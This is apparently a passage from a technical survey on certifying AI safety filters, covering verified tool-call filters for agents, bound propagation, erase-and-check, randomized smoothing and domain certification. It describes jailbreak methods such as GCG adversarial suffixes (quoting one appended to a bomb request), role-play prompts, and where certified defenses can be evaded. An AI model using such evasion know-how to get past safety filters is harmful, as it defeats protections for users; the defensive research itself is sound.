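Comparing several translations catches disagreements between language models, but not mistakes they share. Shared mistakes are a concern because many requirements have more than one plausible formula. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might translate this as requiring any valid credential, certificates on both sides, or certificates plus a signed token specific to payments. If the service handles credit cards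 under rules that require payment-specific authorization, only the last translation is strict enough.

Acar and Goldweber, working at AWS, had experts judge the formulas that different methods chose for 20 cloud-security requirements. Choosing the most common formula was unsafe in five of the 20 cases. Automated Reasoning checks are stricter, since by default they require all the translations of an answer to agree. Acar and Goldweber's own method uses a solver to arrange the candidate formulas from strict to loose. A language model then judges, one small step at a time, whether the extra cases that a looser formula allows would still satisfy the requirement. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. In another 152, the researchers confirmed that three formulas were too weak, but they inspected only cases that another language model had flagged, so there may have been more.

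Disagreement between translations is still useful as a warning that a rule may be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that formalizing the same requirement several times exposed ambiguities in requirements for medical devices. Someone then has to resolve each ambiguity by deciding what the requirement's author meant.

People also need help reading the result. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which participants reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when participants had a tool that computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. A customer who reviews a page of formulas without concrete examples of what the rules permit may therefore confirm very little.

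### Verified policies in research systems

Several research groups have built and tested filters of this kind for agents. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, uses a language model to write the filter. The model turns a security request in English into a Python function and a list of conditions the function must meet. A verification program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets them, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt.

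On a benchmark of attacks against agents in ten settings, 51.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none succeeded against the same agent with VeriGuard. A language model that simply judged whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack. But the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the language model judge. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the proof made the agent safer, although the proof may guard against errors that these attacks didn't exploit.

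VeriGuard also has the extraction problem from the refund example. Nagini's proof covers the Python function, but at run time a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. One of the project's prompts includes a request to email two people that gives an address for only one, yet the sample output lists addresses for both. In such a case, even a proved rule against emailing outsiders would be checking an address that the model had guessed.

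*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reading the tool call directly and taking other facts from the business's own database. Its rules can also refer to earlier events, which is necessary in the example of the fifty refunds. A rule can require that the agent looked up an order before changing it, or compare a payment with the remaining budget. The system records each approved call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time operation while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the filter's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules for every possible history.

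The researchers tested LeanGuard on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with five Qwen models as agents. Without the filter, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid. With it they carried out none, and the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the filter explained its refusals. A language-model judge still found breaches of the original English policies in 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7% without the filter. The judge makes mistakes, but some breaches would be expected to remain because the researchers formalized only the parts of each policy that a filter on tool calls can enforce.

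The filter reduced the agents' success on legitimate tasks much more in a second test, on resisting malicious instructions. Their success rate fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, while that of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change anything, so the filter correctly blocked much of the work.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) enforces rules but doesn't prove anything about them. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. With handwritten rules, the system intercepted over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in tests of a household robot. The robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the code rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so these figures may not hold for risks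 that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the robot's rules, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

One of the robot's rules stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that should not get wet. A solver could easily prove that the robot never pours when a single logical condition is false. But that condition is a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants, and a person or a language model had to decide what belongs on it. Such decisions are few and easy to inspect for amounts, roles and dates, but much harder for free text. The hospital from the earlier example could have a solver prove that its filter blocks every message for which the variable "selfHarm" is true, but something, usually a trained classifier, still has to read the message and set that variable.

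## Proving properties of a trained classifier

The classifier that sets "selfHarm" is a fixed series of calculations, so one can in principle prove things about it. The hospital might want a proof that every message in some large set scores above 0.62, the threshold in its claim. Running the classifier on each message could take too long, so verification tools calculate limits on the score for a whole region of inputs at once.

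### Following a range through the layers

A neural network transforms numbers in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A verification tool starts from a region of inputs, usually a box that sets a minimum and maximum for each input feature. It calculates the range of every sum in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate the ranges in the second, and continues until it has a range for the score. This layer-by-layer calculation is called bound propagation. If the lower end of the score's range is above the threshold, the filter blocks every input in the box.

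Consider a toy network with a single input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1:

> a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), z = 1.5 − a − b

Suppose the filter blocks whenever z is above 0. It then always blocks, because b is 0 when x is positive and a is 0 when x is negative, so z never falls below 0.5. The simplest method can't prove this. It uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range for z of −0.5 to 1.5. That range is too wide because the method treats a and b separately and ignores that both depend on x.

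Better methods keep that connection by using straight lines as limits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels, so a + b is at most 1 and z is at least 0.5. CROWN, a widely used method, uses linear limits like these.

Splitting the box also works. b is 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and a is 0 when x is between −1 and 0, so simple ranges are enough to show that z is at least 0.5 in each half. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can in principle settle any such question about a ReLU network. But every ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion cases.

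As *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains, bound propagation may fail to certify a true claim but never certifies a false one, assuming the software has no bugs. To gauge how far a proven limit falls short of the true one, researchers can attack the same network. If they prove that no failure occurs within a distance of 0.01 from some input, and an attack finds a failure at 0.03, the true limit is between the two.

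### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each with either a proof or a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on five of the problem sets show that verifiers handle some kinds of problems better than others.

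| Networks | Learned numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 dataset | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

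The difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, some of which let only a single pixel change. It also resolved 20 of 21 problems about image generators, some of which used transformers and which had up to 68 million parameters. Those generators had only five inputs, while the vision transformer problems let all 3,072 input values change at once.

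The two vision transformers were also much simpler than any language model. They had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B, the basis of the largest classifier in the study by Kezins and colleagues, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. The transformers also classified only about 60% of images correctly. However, the designers had removed the images that a basic method could verify easily, so the tool would probably do better on a random selection.

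Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proofs may be correct, but the problem set was unlikely to expose a false one, because its designers had also removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, trained six image classifiers this way and tried to prove or disprove 10,000 properties for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 undecided.

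This kind of training can also reduce accuracy. When Kaulen trained one design to withstand changes of 2/255 in each color value, it classified 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tool could prove the result for 66%. When he trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. In a safety filter, a similar loss of accuracy would mean more misses, more false alarms, or both.

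### Attention and softmax

Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax uses exponentials and division, and layer normalization also uses division. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* notes that exact solvers based on linear arithmetic cannot represent these operations, so verifiers must approximate them.

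An approximation can lose information even with only two tokens. If each raw score can be anything from 0 to 1, each token's share can be anything from 27% to 73%. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for both shares being 73% at once, which is impossible because the shares must add up to 100%. The analysis of the next layer then starts from a region that includes impossible cases, and further approximations enlarge that region.

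Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) reduce these losses in *Vertex-Softmax*. They point out that existing verifiers approximate softmax without regard to what the network later computes from its outputs. They prove that, for given ranges of the raw scores, the worst case always lies at a corner of the box these ranges define, and that a tool needs to check only about as many corners as there are tokens. The resulting bounds are the tightest possible from these ranges alone, so any further gain requires information about how the scores vary together. They tested the method on attention models for small images, such as handwritten digits.

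*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends such proofs to pretrained language models, including GPT-2. Its representation handles some of the multiplications in attention exactly, but softmax, layer normalization and the functions between layers still require approximation. None of this work provides an end-to-end proof for a guardrail classifier with billions of parameters.

### Drawing a box around a sentence

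Even with a faster verifier, researchers would still have to choose a set of inputs worth verifying. For image classifiers, the set of images that differ only slightly in their pixels from a given image works well, but text has no equally natural choice.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a tool can draw a box around that list. But almost none of the points in the box correspond to a token. If the box is small, the original text may be the only real text in it, and then the proof shows no more than running the filter once would. A larger box may include other words, but they don't necessarily mean the same thing. Words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", often have similar representations because they appear in similar contexts.

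safeNLP, the set of sentence-classifier problems in VNN-COMP, uses boxes based on real sentences. The sentences are questions to medical chatbots and questions that ask whether a chatbot is human. Its designers changed characters and words in each sentence and had a language model paraphrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, converted the variants into points, and each box is the smallest one that contains all the points for one sentence. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

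The α,β-CROWN tool proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks inside such boxes. The designers suggest that verified models of this kind could screen inputs for larger systems. However, the proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 learned numbers, and not Sentence-BERT, the much larger model that does most of the language processing and produces the classifier's input. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

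### Proving only the final step

Luca Arnaboldi, one of safeNLP's designers, is also a co-author of the study by Kezins and colleagues, which adapts this approach to guardrail classifiers. The team avoids the difficulty of the transformer by leaving it out of the proof. In their classifiers, the transformer reduces the whole text to one list of numbers, x. The last step, called the classification head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a harm score between 0 and 1:

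> z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
>
> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function in the second line, the sigmoid, always rises as z rises, so the lowest score in a region occurs where z is lowest. In a box, each coordinate xᵢ can take any value from its lower limit lᵢ to its upper limit uᵢ, whatever the others are. We can therefore minimize each term separately. If the weight is positive, the term is smallest at the lower limit, and if the weight is negative, at the upper limit. Adding up the smallest terms gives the formula:

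> z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

For example, suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, b is −0.5, and the coordinates range from 1 to 2, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2.

| Weight | Range | Value that makes the term smallest | Smallest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The terms add up to 1, so z_min is 0.5 and the lowest score in the box is 0.62. This proves that the classifier blocks every point in the box at a threshold of 0.5. The proof fails at a threshold of 0.7, where the corner (1, 1, 0) is a counterexample.

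The formula always gives an actual point in the box, so it never leaves a question undecided, as bound propagation through many layers can. It is also fast, requiring one small calculation per coordinate.

If the box extends the same distance ε from a central point along every axis, the lowest z is its value at the center minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. *LeanVerifier*, a tool in research preview, checks a condition of this form using exact fractions. It supports only classifiers that consist of such a weighted sum, not neural networks.

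### Why every box configuration failed

Kezins and colleagues trained their BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B classifiers on the AEGIS 2.0 safety dataset, then ran 10,000 toxic items from ToxiGen through each classifier and recorded the numbers that reached the head. To make a box fit these points closely, they first rotated the coordinates to match the directions in which the points spread out most. They rotated the weights in the same way, so the scores did not change.

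They tried one box around all the points and several smaller boxes around clusters of points. For each classifier, they checked both arrangements at the balanced threshold and at the threshold that gave no misses in testing. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. Every configuration contained at least one point that scored too low. With several boxes, this result applies to the set as a whole, so some individual boxes may have passed.

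The single boxes were certain to fail. Each contained all 10,000 toxic items, including the known ones that score far below the threshold, and a box cannot pass if an item inside it fails. The formula therefore showed nothing beyond what an ordinary test on the same items would have found. It would have been more informative if the classifier had blocked every known item, because the calculation would then have checked the space between them.

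The formula's counterexamples are lists of numbers, which the researchers consider impossible to turn back into text. A developer who receives one cannot read it, judge whether it is harmful, or tell whether any text would produce it. The evidence that the classifiers miss real texts labeled toxic therefore comes from testing.

The label "toxic" also needs care. The researchers print two of the exchanges the classifiers missed. In one, a series of slurs about Chinese people gets a reply that repeats one of them. In the other, a list of sexist remarks gets a harmless reply about news articles from the Philadelphia area. Whether the second exchange counts as a miss depends on whether the filter is supposed to classify the request, the reply or both, so the labeling guide has to specify which.

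### What the boxes contained

If one of the boxes had passed, the value of the proof would have depended on how many new toxic texts fell inside the box. To measure this, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on the remaining 100 and on 100 harmless texts. The single box for GPT-2 captured 83% of the new toxic texts, but the one for Llama captured only 23%. A proof for Llama would therefore have left out 77% of the new toxic texts, even though they came from the same dataset as the texts used to build the box. Using several boxes raised Llama's coverage to at most 28%.

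The researchers attribute Llama's low figure to how widely the model spreads its representations of harm. But much of the drop would occur in any space with so many dimensions. If new items resemble the old ones, the chance that a new item falls outside the range of the previous 9,900 on a given coordinate is 2 in 9,901. Llama uses 4,096 coordinates. If they varied independently, only about 44% of new items would fall within the range on all of them. With 768 coordinates, the number in the smallest version of GPT-2, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the 83% the researchers measured.

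A box can also contain too many harmless items. Kezins and colleagues report a "precision" of 56% for GPT-2's box, which they define as the share of harmless items that the box leaves out. So 44 of the 100 harmless test items fell inside the box, where the classifier was supposed to block everything. (By the usual definition, precision would be about 65%.) A classifier that met this specification would have an unacceptable false alarm rate. Anyone validating the GPT-2 box would have rejected it before trying to prove anything about it.

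The formula also implies that an operator can always make a box pass without retraining the classifier, by lowering the threshold below the lowest score in the box. Llama's single box contains an item that scored 0.003, so the threshold would have to drop from 0.80 to below 0.003, and the filter would probably block many more harmless messages.

### What "coverage" means

Kezins and colleagues also tried a less demanding approach, which requires only most of the toxic region to score above the threshold. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the 10,000 points. A Gaussian mixture is a probability distribution made up of one or more bell-shaped components, each with its own center, spread and share of the total. They used three components for GPT-2 and Llama and one for BERT.

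Since the head only computes a weighted sum, each cloud produces a bell curve of z values. The researchers convert the threshold τ into a value of z, ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and calculate how much of each curve lies above it. They then add up the results, weighted by each cloud's share, to get the coverage, which is the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold.

Suppose there is a single cloud whose z values have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a z of 0, and 93% of the curve lies above that. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a z of about 0.85, and 74% of the curve lies above that.

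The next table compares the published coverage with results on the 200 test items, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Threshold | Coverage | Toxic test items blocked (of 100) | Harmless test items blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
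| Llama | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

Coverage does not measure false alarms, so a classifier can raise its coverage by blocking almost everything. GPT-2 reached 98% coverage at a threshold where it blocked 83 of the 100 harmless items.

Coverage is hard to rely on even as a measure of misses. If the fitted bell-shaped distributions described toxic texts well, coverage should be close to the share of toxic items the classifier blocks. But at the thresholds meant to balance the two kinds of error, BERT blocked 86 of 100 toxic items with a coverage of 55%, and Llama blocked all 100 with a coverage of 80%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance if the 100 items were a random sample of the 10,000. Either the test items were unusually easy, or the fitted distributions describe the data poorly.

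The researchers could count how many of the 10,000 items each classifier misses, but they published only the lowest scores. BERT's 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.13 is rounded, and at least one of the toxic items used to fit the distribution scored 0.070, below that threshold.

The comparison between classifiers is also uncertain. The clouds fitted for BERT and GPT-2 account for how the coordinates vary together. Llama has too many coordinates for that, so the researchers treated them as independent within each cloud, which they acknowledge may underestimate the spread of the harmful points. Some of the difference between 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama may therefore come from the fitting method.

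Kezins and colleagues call these figures "probabilistic certificates". The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but nothing in the proof connects that distribution to the patients' messages, which the hospital needs to know about. Even if the researchers fitted a new distribution to examples of self-harm, the mix of live messages could change from month to month.

Leaving out the transformer also limits what the method can show about attackers. When someone rewords a harmful message, the transformer determines the new version's embedding, which may fall outside the box and far from the fitted clouds. A guarantee against rewording has to start from the text and specify which edits the attacker may make.

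## Guarantees that survive changes to the prompt

Researchers can prove guarantees about how a filter handles altered prompts even when they cannot analyze its network. They wrap the filter in a simple procedure, such as running it on many versions of the same prompt, and prove the guarantee for that procedure.

Much of this work responds to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack program from 2023. GCG searches for a string of tokens that an attacker can add to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. The strings usually look like gibberish. In one example, a request for bomb-making instructions ends with "hilt thou ordinary the our tly".

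### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defense called erase-and-check. It requires an existing filter and a value d, the largest number of added tokens the defense should withstand.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt. If the filter flags it, block the prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. If the filter flags that, block the prompt.
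3. Repeat step 2 until d tokens are gone.
4. Let the prompt through only if the filter flagged none of these versions.

Suppose d is 20, the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds seven tokens to the end of P. After seven deletions the remaining text is exactly P, so the filter flags it and the procedure blocks the prompt. The same reasoning works for any sequence of up to d added tokens, including those that no attack program has found yet. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter are enough to block P followed by any one of them.

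The guarantee holds only if the filter catches P itself. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, with instructions to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. It flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public set. The guaranteed detection rate for those prompts with any suffix of up to 20 tokens is therefore also 92%, and the team could establish this without running any attacks. With the same limit, erase-and-check let through 97% of 520 harmless prompts that ChatGPT had written.

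The results were better with DistilBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned for the task. It caught all 120 harmful test prompts, and erase-and-check with this filter let through 98% of the harmless ones. Without the erasing step, 12 tokens added by GCG were enough to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The 92% and 100% figures are test results. The proof shows only that adding a suffix cannot raise the filter's miss rate. If the same filter caught 70% of the self-harm messages that reach the hospital, the guaranteed rate there would be 70%.

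### The price of extra checks

An attacker can also put tokens in the middle of a prompt. To guard against this, erase-and-check has to try deleting every possible block of tokens, or every possible combination of tokens. The table shows how many versions the filter must check for a 50-token input, including the attacker's tokens.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
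| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | 18,260,636 |

The third figure is the sum of one original input, 50 ways to delete one token, 1,225 ways to delete two and 19,600 ways to delete three. In tests with DistilBERT on one graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. They knew of no attack that scatters tokens like this.

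They also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no guarantee because it may skip P.

Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each version of a harmless prompt, it would block 10% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 98% after 811. In practice, the versions overlap heavily, so the filter's errors tend to coincide and the false alarm rate rises more slowly. The rate was 3% for Llama 2 with suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

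Some of these false alarms follow from the guarantee. Suppose a parent asks the hospital's assistant, "How many bleach tablets will kill the mold in our bathroom?" Deleting the last five words leaves "How many bleach tablets will kill". If the filter flags that fragment, erase-and-check has to block the whole question because it cannot distinguish an innocent ending from an attacker's suffix.

Training can reduce the problem. With blocks inserted anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell so quickly that the researchers stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of them at 30 tokens, probably because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labeled as safe.

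### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing, a method from image classification, also runs a classifier on many versions of an input. But it alters the input at random and returns the most common label, so its guarantee can cover replaced tokens as well as added ones.

In one form of the method, each copy includes only some of the message's tokens. Suppose a message has 50 tokens, and each copy includes 10 of them, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces one token, 80% of the possible copies don't include it, so the classifier's votes on those copies stay the same. The attacker can therefore change at most 20% of the votes. If the classifier labeled more than 70% of the possible copies "harmful" before the change, it will still label more than half of them "harmful" afterward.

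In general, if a message has N tokens, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker replaces R, the share of copies the attacker cannot affect is:

> u = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. For the 50-token message, the formula gives these limits:

| Tokens replaced | Votes the attacker can change | "Harmful" votes needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | More than 70% |
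| 2 | 36% | More than 86% |
| 3 | 49.6% | More than 99.6% |
| 4 | 60% | No share is enough |

Showing the classifier fewer tokens would allow for more replacements, but it would have to judge the message from even less text. In practice, the defender estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 to judge prompts with many tokens hidden. They report that this cut the success rate of GCG-style attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a method that scrambles characters.

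However, their condition for the guarantee is too weak. It requires the winning side's lead, as a share of all votes, to exceed 1 − 2u, whereas the argument above requires 2 − 2u. For example, if a message has three tokens and each copy shows two of them, there are three possible copies, and all three might vote "harmful". Replacing one token affects two of the copies, and if both switch, the message gets through. Here u is 1/3, so their condition requires a lead of more than 1/3. The actual lead is 1, so the formula wrongly certifies the message against one replacement. This error affects any guarantees calculated from the formula, but not the measured attack results.

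*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more general way to calculate guarantees for smoothed defenses. It assumes the worst-case classifier that fits the observed vote, whose "harmful" votes fall on the copies that the attacker's edit makes rarest. Finding this classifier is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about filling a limited space.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a filter that reads text and images together. They used memes in which the text and the picture each look harmless alone but are hateful in combination. They evaluated 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods gave some guarantee. On average, smoothing the text alone gave a guarantee against about three added tokens or about one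 replaced token. The average for replaced tokens fell to 0.33 when the method also had to allow for image changes.

Even these small guarantees required a very low threshold. The filter blocks an item if more than about one in 22,000 of its altered copies is classified as unsafe, so a few misclassified copies could block a harmless item. The full analysis used 10,000 copies and took about 500 seconds per item on a high-end graphics processor. A faster variant took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

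Delattre and colleagues explain that the figures are small because changing one or two tokens is often enough to make the model classify an unsafe prompt as safe. The new classification may well be correct. Replacing one token turns "How do I make a bomb?" into "How do I make a cake?", so a filter guaranteed to block the first question after any one-token replacement would also have to block the second.

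### What SmoothLLM assumes about the attack

SmoothLLM, introduced in 2023, applies voting to the language model's answers. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes perhaps 10% of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A classifier labels each answer harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns an answer from the larger group. A few typos often break a GCG string, and the model then refuses the request.

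The original guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the proof. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. With N copies, the probability that the defense works is:

> Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

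With N copies, the chance of a successful defense is the chance of getting at least N/2 heads from N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the chance of success to 99.4%.

The arithmetic behind SmoothLLM's guarantee is correct, but the guarantee covers only k-unstable suffixes, meaning those that typos reliably break. The defender cannot check for this property in strings nobody has seen. Erase-and-check does not need this assumption and covers every suffix up to a given length.

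Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success rates fell quickly as more characters changed but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the fitted curve levels off at a 1.3% success rate.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow the attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k characters are changed. In their example, an organization wants to defeat at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, so it accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changed characters, so k is 6. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough.

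This is more realistic, but the estimate of ε is an average over many attacks, while the voting formula needs a value for each suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any number of typos and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is 5%, and with α at 0.95 the formula predicts that ten copies will stop more than 99.999% of attacks. The real figure is 95%, because a suffix that survives typos will win the vote every time. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt this way, and they leave changes of meaning to future work.

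An attack may also have no suffix. A prompt that asks the model to play a character with no rules spreads the attack over the whole text, so typos barely affect it and there is no separate part to erase. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on fluent prompts of this kind and found that neither gave consistent protection.

### A limit on each answer, whatever the prompt

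Domain certification makes no assumptions about the prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents it for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. The paper's system, VALID, uses a capable language model L and a much smaller guide model G, which is trained only on text about the permitted topic. G never sees the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot manipulate it directly.

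When a user sends a prompt x, L proposes an answer y of N tokens. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, with G(y), the probability of the same text under the guide. It accepts the answer if

> log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where k is a limit that the operator sets. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer. An off-topic answer usually fails because its text is far less likely under G than under L.

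For every prompt x, the probability that the whole system outputs y is at most:

> 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

If L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), the test rejects y and the system never outputs it. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so over at most T attempts the system outputs y with a probability of at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This limit does not contain x, so it holds for prompts in any wording or language, including whole conversations.

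Suppose k is 3, T is 1, and an answer has 20 tokens. If G gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, the limit is (8 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−22. If G gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.2, the limit is (8 × 0.2)^20, which is greater than 1 and so restricts nothing. The limit is weaker for short off-topic answers because there are fewer small numbers to multiply.

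Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of the off-topic test texts had a limit below 10^−10. For the medical system, they used Llama-3-8B as L and trained a guide with 184 million parameters on about 200,000 questions and answers. The off-topic texts for this system came from a general question-answering dataset. To bring the limit for all of these texts down to 10^−5, the system had to reject 15% of on-topic texts.

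They also measured how much VALID reduced accuracy on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right answer and VALID accepted the reference explanation.

| Limit for every off-topic test text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The guarantee applies to each off-topic text separately, not to off-topic answers as a whole. If a bomb recipe has ten steps and each step has ten possible wordings, there are 10^10 versions of it. Even with a limit of 10^−10 for each version, the limits add up to 1, so the guarantee does not limit the chance that the system will output one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total and instead use the worst case in a finite test set, which may not include the worst off-topic answer.

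An answer can also be on topic but unsafe. In the researchers' example, a tax chatbot correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. VALID might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower, because G evaluates only the answer. The researchers also warn that G often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. This is a serious limitation for the hospital. VALID could make a particular bomb recipe extremely unlikely, but G may give a high probability to information about lethal doses because it appears in ordinary medical writing.

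### Edits and changes of meaning

The hospital's filter has to handle requests that patients reword, translate or spread over several messages. The three approaches cover these changes to very different degrees.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Rewording the request | Translating it | Spreading it over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to d tokens added to a prompt that the filter catches | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
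| Randomized smoothing | A few token edits or, for SmoothLLM, suffixes that typos break | Excluded beyond those edits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Domain certification | Any prompt, for one exact answer at a time | Included | Included | Included, but only for each answer separately |

Domain certification covers any change to the request but not rewording of the answer, since each new wording is a different text with its own limit. It also does not cover harm that arises only when a user combines several acceptable answers.

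The hospital could still use erase-and-check to guarantee that if the filter catches a message, adding a suffix of up to 20 tokens cannot get that message past it. This would be a useful addition to the hospital's claim, but it would not establish the claim's 10% limit on successful attacks, because users can rewrite their messages however they like.

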